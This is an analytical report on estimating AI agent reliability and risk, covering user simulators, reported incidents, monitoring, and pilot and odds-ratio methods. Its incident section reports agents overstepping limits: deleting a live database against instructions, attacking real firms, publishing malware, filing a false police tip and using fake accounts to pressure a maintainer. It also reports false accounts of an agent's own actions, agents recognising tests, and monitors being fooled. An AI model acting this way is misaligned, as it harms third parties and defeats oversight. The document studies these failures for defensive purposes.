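Two simulators can produce the same success rate for different reasons. In October 2026, Kantharuban and Mueller examined why conversations failed. They took 483 conversations between people and GPT-5.2 from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, then ran the same agent on the same tasks with simulators. A language model assigned each failure to the agent, the user or the test environment. Before this, a researcher had reviewed three batches of 100 labels and corrected only one label in the last batch.

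The table shows results for people and selected simulators. PPol, USP and CUE are methods for making a simulator behave more like a person, and Kantharuban and Mueller developed CUE.

| Customer | Agent's success rate | Share of failures the customer caused |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, standard prompt | 70% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard prompt | 40% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with CUE | 73% | 16% |
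| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with PPol | 27% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with USP | 7% | 94% |

Depending on the simulator, the simulated customer caused between 9% and 94% of failures. With PPol, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored higher than any other simulator on one measure of natural behaviour, but it played the assigned customer so badly that the agent usually failed. That measure favours PPol because its developers optimised it using the same features. Still, the result shows that sounding like a person is not enough to make a good simulator. The standard prompt often reproduced people's results as well as the more elaborate methods did.

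A test with a helpful simulator could easily miss some failures caused by the agent. One customer gave a first name, a postcode and the user ID "noah_ito_3850", and the agent kept asking for the last name. A simulator that gives a full name at the start would not expose this problem.

Seshadri and colleagues found the user alone at fault in 62.2% of a sample of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of a matching sample with simulated users. The 62.2% is much higher than the 21% above, perhaps partly because Seshadri and colleagues used an older agent and labelled the failures themselves. The definition of fault may also explain some of the difference. If a customer makes a false claim and the agent acts on it without checking, one reviewer might blame the customer, but the agent is at fault under Kantharuban and Mueller's categories. Neither study gives a reliable estimate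 of how often customers cause failures in general.

### Why rare errors and large shifts are compatible

Reviewers who looked for serious simulator mistakes have often found very few. Shi and colleagues had two people check 194 banking conversations, and only 4 contained an error that could have stopped a correct agent from succeeding. Chen and colleagues judged 4 of 312 simulated replies (1.3%) to be wrong. GPT-5.5's success rate varied only from 39.2% to 44.5% with different models behind their simulator, and some of that variation could be chance.

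Simulated users can also be hard to tell from real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four people compared pairs of conversations and tried to pick the one with a real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

These results are consistent with the large shifts in scores, mainly because a count of critical errors leaves out anything that makes the task easier. Suppose an agent would forget to ask for a necessary detail in 20 of 100 conversations. A simulator that always volunteers the detail could raise the success rate by 20 points without making a critical error. Similarly, a simulated customer who is always polite and precise may follow every instruction and still be much easier to serve than a real one.

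The low error rates also come from particular simulators. Shi and colleagues chose a model they had found to make few critical errors, and wrote rules for how it should react at important moments. Barres and colleagues earlier found critical errors in 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline conversations when GPT-4.1 played the customer. The 15-point range in Jain and Sandhu's experiment is the difference between the best and worst of seven simulators, so it can be large even if some simulators rarely make mistakes. If the 134 departures from the goal came mostly from the weakest simulators, they could explain much of that range.

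Chen and colleagues' simulator has few opportunities to make mistakes. It holds a short list of questions and answers, gives an answer only if the agent asks the matching question, and otherwise tells the agent to decide for itself. This keeps the test stable but removes much of the variety that makes real customers difficult. Their 1.3% error rate is per reply. If errors were independent, about 12% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one, although most of their tasks need only one to three answers.

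A realism score is not enough to judge whether a user simulator is good enough, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They deliberately gave a simulator ten faults, such as approving broken work, revealing all its requirements at the start and favouring one agent, and tested whether four existing sets of realism measures detected them. The sets from *SWE-Together* and another project each detected six, a third set detected five, and the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. Some scores rose when the simulator approved broken work.

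Their measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed both the measures and the faults. When they applied the measures to six simulators, no single simulator was best at all three of ranking agents, matching the behaviour of users as a group, and staying true to individual users. A team comparing two agents may therefore need a different simulator from a team predicting how real customers will behave.

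One of the planted faults made the simulator end conversations too early. The unaltered simulator wrote more messages than real users did, so ending its conversations early brought their length closer to the human average. Several realism scores went up, even though the simulated customers now left before checking the agent's work.

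## What reported mishaps show about rich environments

Most of the experiments so far used simulated systems, where a mistaken refund costs nobody any money. Real mishaps show how an agent's error can affect systems that people rely on. The table covers six, each with a public account from the organisation involved or the person who lost data. The first two are deletions by coding agents. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed the other four in 2026.

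| Incident | What was within reach | What the agent assumed or stated | What turned the error into harm | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | One user's files | A new folder existed | A command that overwrites files without asking | Listing the folder first |
| Replit, July 2025 | An application's code and live database | The database was empty | Development work ran on live data | Separate databases |
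| Claude Opus 4.7, security tests | The open internet, by mistake | A real company was part of the exercise | The company's name resembled the fictional target's | An isolated network |
| Claude Mythos 5, security test | The open internet, by mistake | The internet was simulated | Outside systems installed what it published | An isolated network |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2026 | Randomly selected live websites | It had seen a suspect | A police form that accepts tips from anyone | Saved copies of the pages |
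| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI, July 2026 | The open internet, on purpose | A real person was simulated | Live access during a task with no apparent solution | A restricted network |

### Mistakes about state

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding agent. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. According to Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before it.

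The agent was working in a simple environment, with one user's files and a few basic commands, and listing the new folder would have revealed the problem. The agent that bought an unwanted banana in ComplexMCP made a similar mistake with seven applications available. Having few systems does not protect against this kind of error, because an agent can act on an unchecked assumption even in a single system.

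Replit sells an agent that builds and runs web applications. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, reported in the same month that the agent had deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. In an explanation Lemkin posted, the agent said it had seen empty query results and run a command without approval. It also said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. The false claim about recovery could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on the data.

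Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded that the deletion should never have been possible and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. A wrong command would then delete test records, though the agent would be no less likely to run one.

### Test systems connected to live ones

The boundary between test and live systems can fail in several ways. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, separates recent incidents by how the agents reached the internet: OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment, agents at Anthropic and Meta were connected by accident, and AISI deliberately switched on internet access.

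In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving accidental internet connections. All four happened in exercises from the same outside partner, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a test network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

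In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company, and a real company had a similar name. The agent recognised that this company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and it was reachable over the network. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The agent attacked the same company in four separate runs, so the mistake was probably not a one-off.

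Anthropic then restarted Opus 4.7 from points in the saved record and changed the information it could see. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This is close to a matched comparison. It suggests that the unclear boundary was a cause of this incident and that a list of permitted targets would have reduced the risk.

The same method gave a different result for Claude Mythos 5. In another exercise, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed the package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that the internet it was using was simulated, and CyberScoop reports that the model cited a system date in 2026 as proof.

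Making it clearer that the environment was real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but barely changed its actions. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual tool results from the incident, without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but was less likely to do so in the middle of the task.

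An agent can also reach real systems when its test environment fails. Anthropic has confirmed that a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, says these were 20 incomplete visa applications, which agents filed with the State Department after practice environments failed to load. Anthropic chose not to name the organisations involved, so these details are less certain than the submission itself. If they are right, a team should check what its agent can reach when the test site is down, as well as when it is working.

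### More access than the task needed

The false police tip came from a test on live web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent a tip through the form, saying it had seen someone matching the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

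The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found that their site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. A more plausible tip might have wasted investigators' time, and the person reading it could not have known it came from a test.

The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report. This gap is understandable, because a ban on all forms would have ruled out many harmless tasks, such as using a search box, and few people would think of a tip as destructive.

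A list of prohibited actions works best when someone can anticipate everything the agent might do. A team can review a billing service's ten tools one by one, but a click on a random web page can do almost anything, so any list will have gaps. It would have been safer to let the agent submit forms only on approved sites, or to give it saved copies of the pages.

The task was also simple by most of the measures in earlier sections. Filling in a form takes one interface and a few actions, and the agent needed no facts from a second system. A risk estimate based on tool count or number of steps would have been low, but the danger came from unrestricted access to other people's websites.

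AISI's tests gave agents even wider access. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they could do if someone misused them. The developer Simon Willison was surprised that the agents ran without any network sandboxing, which would have restricted the outside systems they could contact.

The exercise again required a model to retrieve a secret from a test network. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says the attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

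AISI accidentally set up the exercises without an apparent solution. It believes this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive methods, according to Cyber Daily. It also left out any instruction against deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed one.

A task that the agent can't complete by permitted means is more dangerous when the agent has access to other means. For example, the shop's agent might have to return the kettle to stock without permission to change stock records, but be able to find an administrator's password. Someone can check for both conditions in advance by trying the task with the agent's own permissions and listing everything else those permissions allow.

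Some experimental evidence suggests that access matters in this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises in which they could attack outsiders. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. These models would probably attack more often in an environment with fewer obstacles. The newer Claude models and the two newer OpenAI models mostly cited scope or potential harm as their reason for holding back.

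### When the agent had the limit in front of it

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether an unclear boundary had caused the AISI incident by checking whether better information would have prevented it. They started with the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, which the harness writes when a long run no longer fits in the context. To this they added as many as 16 pieces of information, such as the fact that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it who the maintainer was and what the exercise allowed.

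After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An unclear boundary therefore can't be the main explanation for this model's behaviour. The direct prohibition worked much better than the facts, reducing attacks from 100% of observed runs to 12%. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even 3% would be too high for an action the agent could take thousands of times a day. AISI notes that such a prohibition would normally be in the prompt, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

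The evidence doesn't show that Mythos 5 always knew the limit and ignored it, because a model can answer a direct question correctly yet never consider that question while it works. Across the models tested, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The clearest cases of an agent ignoring a known limit are those where the instruction was in its context, as in the 3 of 25 runs and Lemkin's instruction to the Replit agent.

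Some of the cases in Anthropic's October report are simpler. In one, a model queried a state agency's fee-based database without paying, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. In others, models used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers all of these much less serious than the security incidents. It calls most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

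Complexity doesn't explain this behaviour, because the database had one barrier and the agent went around it. In the 100 simulated exercises, behaviour also depended heavily on the model. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
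| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

All eight models faced the same exercises, so differences in environment can't explain the range from 0% to 60%. Even with an exact count of its tools, systems and permissions, a team wouldn't know which end of this range its agent was on.

The low rates may understate the risk. The newer Claude models more often recognised that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and they may behave differently when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently with real tools, although the attacks still broke its instructions.

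The environment determines what an agent can damage. On an isolated network, for example, an agent cannot contact an outsider, whatever its reason for trying.

### Isolation and monitoring

Anthropic believes that its four security incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. AISI (2026) similarly concluded that test environments have to prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves. With isolation, nobody has to predict whether the agent will misread its environment or ignore an instruction.

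An agent that books flights or answers customers needs live access, so it can't be isolated. Its operator instead has to limit what it can do and watch for unexpected actions. Martin identified a lack of monitoring as the failure the incidents had in common.

Anthropic tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Claude Fable 5's cyberattack filters would have stopped all three. The filters in Claude Code's automatic mode, which look for dangerous actions in general, would have stopped two. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because it also accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation.

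A monitor is harder to mislead if it checks facts that the agent's reasoning can't change, such as whether the agent has contacted an outside address. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The system blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. In July, AISI's security team discovered its own incident through similar evidence, unusual data transfers, but only after the fact.

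These monitors have an advantage in such tests because Anthropic built or chose them after it knew what had gone wrong. They may do less well on a new kind of mistake. The false tip involved no break-in, and its connection to a live website was not unexpected, since the test was meant to use live websites. To catch it, a monitor would have had to judge that this form was different from the harmless ones.

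The affected organisations may not notice either. Two of the three that Anthropic contacted in July had not detected the intrusions, according to CyberScoop.

### What incident reports cannot show

Six incidents can show that a mishap is possible, but not how often it happens. As Rijo points out, Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected.

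Even when a report includes counts, the rate depends on which runs are in the total. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Seven runs out of that total is one in 69 million. AISI's rate for Mythos 5 is about one in five (9 runs in 43).

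None of these figures is the rate for ordinary work. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from runs in which the agent had little opportunity to do similar damage. AISI's runs combined open internet access, disabled safeguards and tasks with no apparent solution, so they were much more likely than usual to go wrong.

Incident reports can't show that rich environments are riskier, because they leave out the runs in which nothing happened. Suppose that 10 agents in a group of 100 delete data by mistake, and 8 of those 10 had access to a live database. The 10 incident reports would be the same whether 80 or 20 of the 100 agents had such access. If 80 had it, the deletion rate was 10% both with and without access. If 20 had it, the rate was 40% with access and 2.5% without, so access was associated with 16 times the risk.

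Reporting is also selective. Anthropic's review began with security tests and later expanded to other runs with internet access, so its findings depended partly on which runs it covered. The first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. A company that searches its records and publishes the results will have more known incidents than one that does neither, so the fact that four of the six cases here involve Claude models doesn't show that Claude is more dangerous than its competitors.

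Dramatic failures are more likely to become public than subtle ones. People share stories about a deleted database, but a shop might never notice that its agent refunded $40 instead of $34. Deletions and intrusions therefore probably make up a larger share of reported mishaps than of all failures, while plausible wrong values make up a smaller share.

The first explanation of an incident can be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The Replit agent's explanation for deleting the database deserves the same caution, since a model can give a plausible but inaccurate account of its actions.

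Most incidents also have several causes. The Replit deletion involved a mistake about state, access to live data and an instruction that the agent did not follow. Correcting any one of these might have prevented the deletion, so dividing the blame among them makes little sense. At least four conditions contributed to the AISI incident: open internet access, disabled safeguards, a task with no apparent solution and no monitor designed to stop the agent.

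Restarting an agent from a saved point can separate some of these causes, as it did for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. It can also show when a good outcome was lucky. In the third of Anthropic's July incidents, an internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs. The public record alone would suggest that the model stops when it identifies a boundary.

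Outsiders can rarely do this kind of analysis, because it requires the full record and access to the same model. Anthropic has agreed to give transcripts and access to its staff to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The public evidence on the 2025 deletions is mainly what the users and companies chose to post.

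## Combining the factors into an estimate for one task

Suppose the shop wants to know how risky it is to let its agent handle kettle refunds. Before the agent does any work, someone can write down the relevant features in a few minutes, then judge separately how likely the agent is to fail and how bad a failure would be.

### What to record

| What to record | Kettle refund | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
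| Tools shown and tools needed | 40 shown, 5 needed; two of the 40 search customer records | Probability |
| Systems the agent writes to, and mismatches between them | Billing, warehouse and email; billing uses its own payment numbers | Both |
| Interface, and whether it covers every required action | API; the agent can't change stock records | Probability |
| Live services and their faults | Billing sometimes times out and doesn't accept idempotency keys | Both |
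| Whether each change can be undone | The refund partly, the email not at all | Cost |
| What the user must supply | Which item is coming back | Probability |
| What else the permissions allow | Refunds of any size on any order | Cost |
| How long a person would take | 10 minutes | Probability |

Writing to several systems and relying on live services can each make a failure more likely and harder to fix.

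A single entry in the table can outweigh all the others. Here, the agent can't complete the refund by permitted means because it has no permission to change stock records. The shop should fix that before it estimates anything.

### Keeping probability and cost apart

If the shop rated each task from 1 to 10, a 6 could mean frequent small failures or rare disasters. The expected cost of an attempt keeps the two parts visible:

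expected cost = Σᵢ pᵢ × cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of one kind of failure and cᵢ is its cost. Suppose the agent gives up on 8% of refunds, which costs $4 of an employee's time each time, and pays twice on 1%, which costs $50 each time. The expected cost is $0.32 + $0.50 = $0.82 per refund. Double payments account for most of that cost, although they are one failure in nine.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also calculates risk by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches. A language model grades severity as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The paper leaves this risk out of its overall reliability score because averaging it with other measures could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. An expected cost can also hide a rare catastrophe,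 so the shop should also write down the worst outcome that the agent's permissions allow.

### Task length and messiness

Tasks with these risk factors also tend to be long. If an agent fails more often when a task involves three systems, the cause may be the number of systems or just the amount of work. In March 2025, METR made the first attempt to separate the effects of features like these from the effect of length.

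Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and had agents attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability.

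They also checked most of the tasks against 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes by itself, whether a single mistake is costly, and whether the work needs real-time coordination. Each factor that applied added one point. For each task, they took the observed success rate, subtracted the rate predicted from the task's length, and compared the difference with the messiness score. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. If two tasks each take a person an hour, but one scores 2 and the other 5, we would expect agents' success rate to be about 24 percentage points lower on the second.

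Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained (R² = 0.251). The score gives every factor the same weight, so it can't show which ones matter. The tasks also covered a narrow range of scores, averaging 3.2 points with none above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. At 12 points, the fitted line would put success 71 percentage points below that of a task with average messiness, which is impossible if that task's success rate is below 71%.

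The 8.1-point figure is adjusted for task length. Most other published effects lack this adjustment, so someone who lowers an estimate because a task is long, and again because it involves several systems, may count the same difficulty twice.

Task length is also hard to judge. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four of a task's true length. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so if someone underestimates a task's length by a factor of four, a predicted success rate of 80% should be about 55%. Length also depends on who does the task. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

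Task length may be of little use for estimating the difficulty of short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Many of the shop's requests fall in that range.

Later work has not produced a better checklist. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested about 25 features of METR's tasks, including whether the agent can easily check its own progress and whether it can recover from every mistake. GPT-5.4 rated each task on these features, and the ratings were compared with how far four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, scored above or below the success rate predicted from task length. Almost none of the features had a clear relationship with these differences. Tasks that needed only known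 approaches were easier, but this was barely significant on one of three measures.

Such features may still be important, because the tasks were all automatically scored software tasks and may have been too alike for the features to show much effect. Across a wider range of work, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents finishing projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, and doing significantly worse on other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update found the same weakness on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

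The rating table is therefore a good way to find problems, but nobody has the evidence to weight its rows and add them up.

### Carrying a published effect over to another task

Sometimes a published experiment is all a team has to go on. It is better to transfer the result as a ratio of odds than as a change in percentage points. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4. In Zheng and colleagues' gateway experiment, adding 1,500 irrelevant tools to a flat list lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 87.2% to 83.3%:

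odds ratio = (0.833/0.167) / (0.872/0.128) = 4.99/6.81 = 0.73

GPT-5.1 fell from 75.3% to 65.3%, an odds ratio of 0.62.

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds on 70% of refunds, which is odds of 2.33, and the shop plans to add 1,500 unrelated tools. Multiplying the odds by 0.73 gives 1.71, or a success rate of 63%. Multiplying by 0.62 instead gives 1.44, or 59%. Subtracting percentage points would give similar answers here, but that method fails when success rates are very low or very high. For example, a 5% success rate can't fall by 10 points, but the odds calculation lowers it to about 3%.

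The calculation assumes that the tools multiply the odds of success by the same factor for the shop's agent and tasks as in the experiment. METR's data give some support to this kind of assumption, because a curve with one slope for all AIs predicted unseen tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each. With a single slope, doubling a task's length multiplies every AI's odds of success by the same factor. But METR thinks the separate slopes may have done worse because they were too noisy to estimate, and the result is about task length, not tools.

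The assumption would fail if the shop's new tools resembled its old ones, since the experiment deliberately left out similar tools. The ratios are also uncertain. If we treat the runs as independent, the 63% could be anywhere from 55% to 70% by chance alone, and the 59% anywhere from 53% to 65%.

An average over many tasks can also hide a much larger effect on some of them. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, always fails on 20, and succeeds 75% of the time on the remaining 20. Extra tools then lower the success rate on those last 20 tasks to 25% and change nothing else. The overall rate falls from 75% to 65%, an odds ratio of 0.62, but the odds ratio for the affected tasks is 0.11. If the shop's refund is like one of the affected tasks, its success rate would fall from 70% to about 21%, not to the 59% that the overall odds ratio implies.

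METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An odds ratio is therefore safer to apply to a whole category of requests with a similar mix of easy and hard ones than to a single task.

### Why several effects don't multiply

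Multiplying the odds ratios for every row of the rating table can give a wrong estimate. In the gateway experiment, switching from flat listing to on-demand discovery with no added tools lowered GPT-5.1's success rate from 75.3% to 47.5%, an odds ratio of 0.30. Multiplying this by the 0.62 for 1,500 extra tools gives a predicted success rate of 36% with both changes. The actual rate was 42%, because on-demand discovery prevents much of the harm that extra tools would do.

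That case was easy because one team measured both effects with the same model, harness and tasks. Usually all three differ between measurements. For example, the choice of simulated user changed GPT-5.5's score by 15 points on customer-service tasks, and the choice between a screen and a fixed set of commands changed other models' scores by 24 to 35 points on desktop tasks. Neither result shows how well an agent would perform if it served customers through a screen.

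Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks whose answers earlier researchers had verified. They then repeated the same tasks with tool faults, with different field names and date formats, and with reworded requests.

Most models coped well with the faults and the new formats. Rewording the request made a bigger difference, and its effect varied widely between models. This ranking is surprising, and it suggests that any rating should include the clarity of the request. But the faults were simple, such as error responses and failed logins, and are probably easier to handle than the late-arriving requests that led to many duplicates in Li's experiment. The researchers also measured each kind of change separately and used one harness per benchmark, so we still don't know how the conditions combine.

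### Running a pilot

The alternative is to try the agent on a sample of the work, using a copy of the shop's data and the same model, harness, tools and permissions it will have in use.

If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs of a task, the exact 95% interval for its success rate is about 68% to 99%. With a true rate of 68%, the agent would succeed in 18 or more runs only about 2.5% of the time, and with a true rate of 99%, it would succeed in 18 or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

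The result is enough to rule out an agent that fails half the time. It would also be a good reason to discard the 63% estimate from the odds calculation, which lies outside the interval. But it doesn't justify promising 90% reliability, and it can't distinguish between two similar configurations. If the agent succeeded in only 14 of 20 runs with a different set of tools, chance could easily explain the difference.

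A small pilot is even less informative about rare failures. If none of the 20 runs refunds a customer twice, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the shop would need 299 runs without a single double refund. Those runs would also have to include timeouts as often as real work does.

The interval assumes that the runs are independent, which they won't be if the shop tries four requests five times each. In METR's data, the repeated runs of an AI on one task all had the same result 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen only about 60% of the time if task length were all that linked the runs. The following formula gives a rough idea of how much information repeated runs lose:

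effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs of each task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If we assume that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results varied, its results imply a ρ of about 0.67. Twenty runs on four tasks would then give only about as much information as five independent runs.

The shop should therefore use 20 different requests from its real mail, with their original wording, and repeat a few of them to check consistency. Repeating one task 20 times makes sense only if the agent's job will be to repeat exactly that task, such as producing the same report every night.

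The pilot also needs a realistic definition of success. *METR research update algorithmic vs holistic evaluation* describes 18 real programming tasks on which early-2025 agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality. Similarly, an agent could refund the right amount but send the customer a confusing email. If a language model plays the customer in the pilot, its behavior will also affect the result.

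### Two tasks side by side

Suppose one model of kettle has a fault, and the shop asks its agent to send a recall notice to the 4,000 people who bought it. The notice is written and the customer list is saved. The shop also wants a slideshow of the year's highlights for the staff party. The figures in the last three rows are guesses for illustration.

| | Recall notice | Party slideshow |
|---|---|---|
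| Tools shown and needed | 12 shown, 2 needed | 150 shown, about 15 needed; three search for images |
| Systems the agent writes to | Email | A new presentation file |
| Interface and coverage | API that covers the whole job | Commands for the text; the screen for placing pictures |
| Live or reversible | Live; nobody can take the emails back | Works on copies; anyone can delete the file |
| What the user must supply | Nothing more | Which photos to use, and which jokes are acceptable |
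| Time a person would need | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| Probability of failure | 1% to 5% | 40% to 60% |
| Cost of a failure | $20,000 | $30 |
| Expected cost per attempt | $200 to $1,000 | $12 to $18 |

The slideshow is at least eight times as likely to fail as the recall notice, but its expected harm is at most a tenth as large. If the agent picks the wrong saved list for the notice, 4,000 people get a warning about a kettle they don't own, and the owners of the faulty one get no warning. If the slideshow is bad, someone asks for another or makes it themselves.

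A pilot would be useful for the slideshow, where five attempts would probably expose the main problems. It would help little with the recall notice, because even after 20 perfect test runs the agent could still have a 14% failure rate, for an expected cost of $2,800. The shop would do better to reduce the cost of a failure, for example by letting the agent send only to the first 50 customers.

### When an estimate goes out of date

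An estimate applies to only one configuration, so the shop should save it with the date, the versions of the model and harness, the tool definitions and the permissions. With 1,500 extra tools in a flat list, replacing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4 raised the success rate by 18 points, and moving GPT-5.1 to another harness raised it by 15. But a newer model isn't safer in every respect. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

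Adding another tool called "send_email" may matter more than adding a hundred unrelated tools, because the agent could send the recall notice through the wrong system. An estimate can also go out of date even if the shop changes nothing, because the companies that provide its tools can change them. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time for this reason.

Old and new estimates are also comparable only if they use the same scoring rules. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

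Changes to the model or harness mainly affect the probability of failure, and rerunning the pilot can detect a large shift. A change in permissions can make failures more costly without changing the pilot's result. If the shop raises the agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000, the agent may succeed just as often on kettles, but its worst mistake now costs a hundred times as much.
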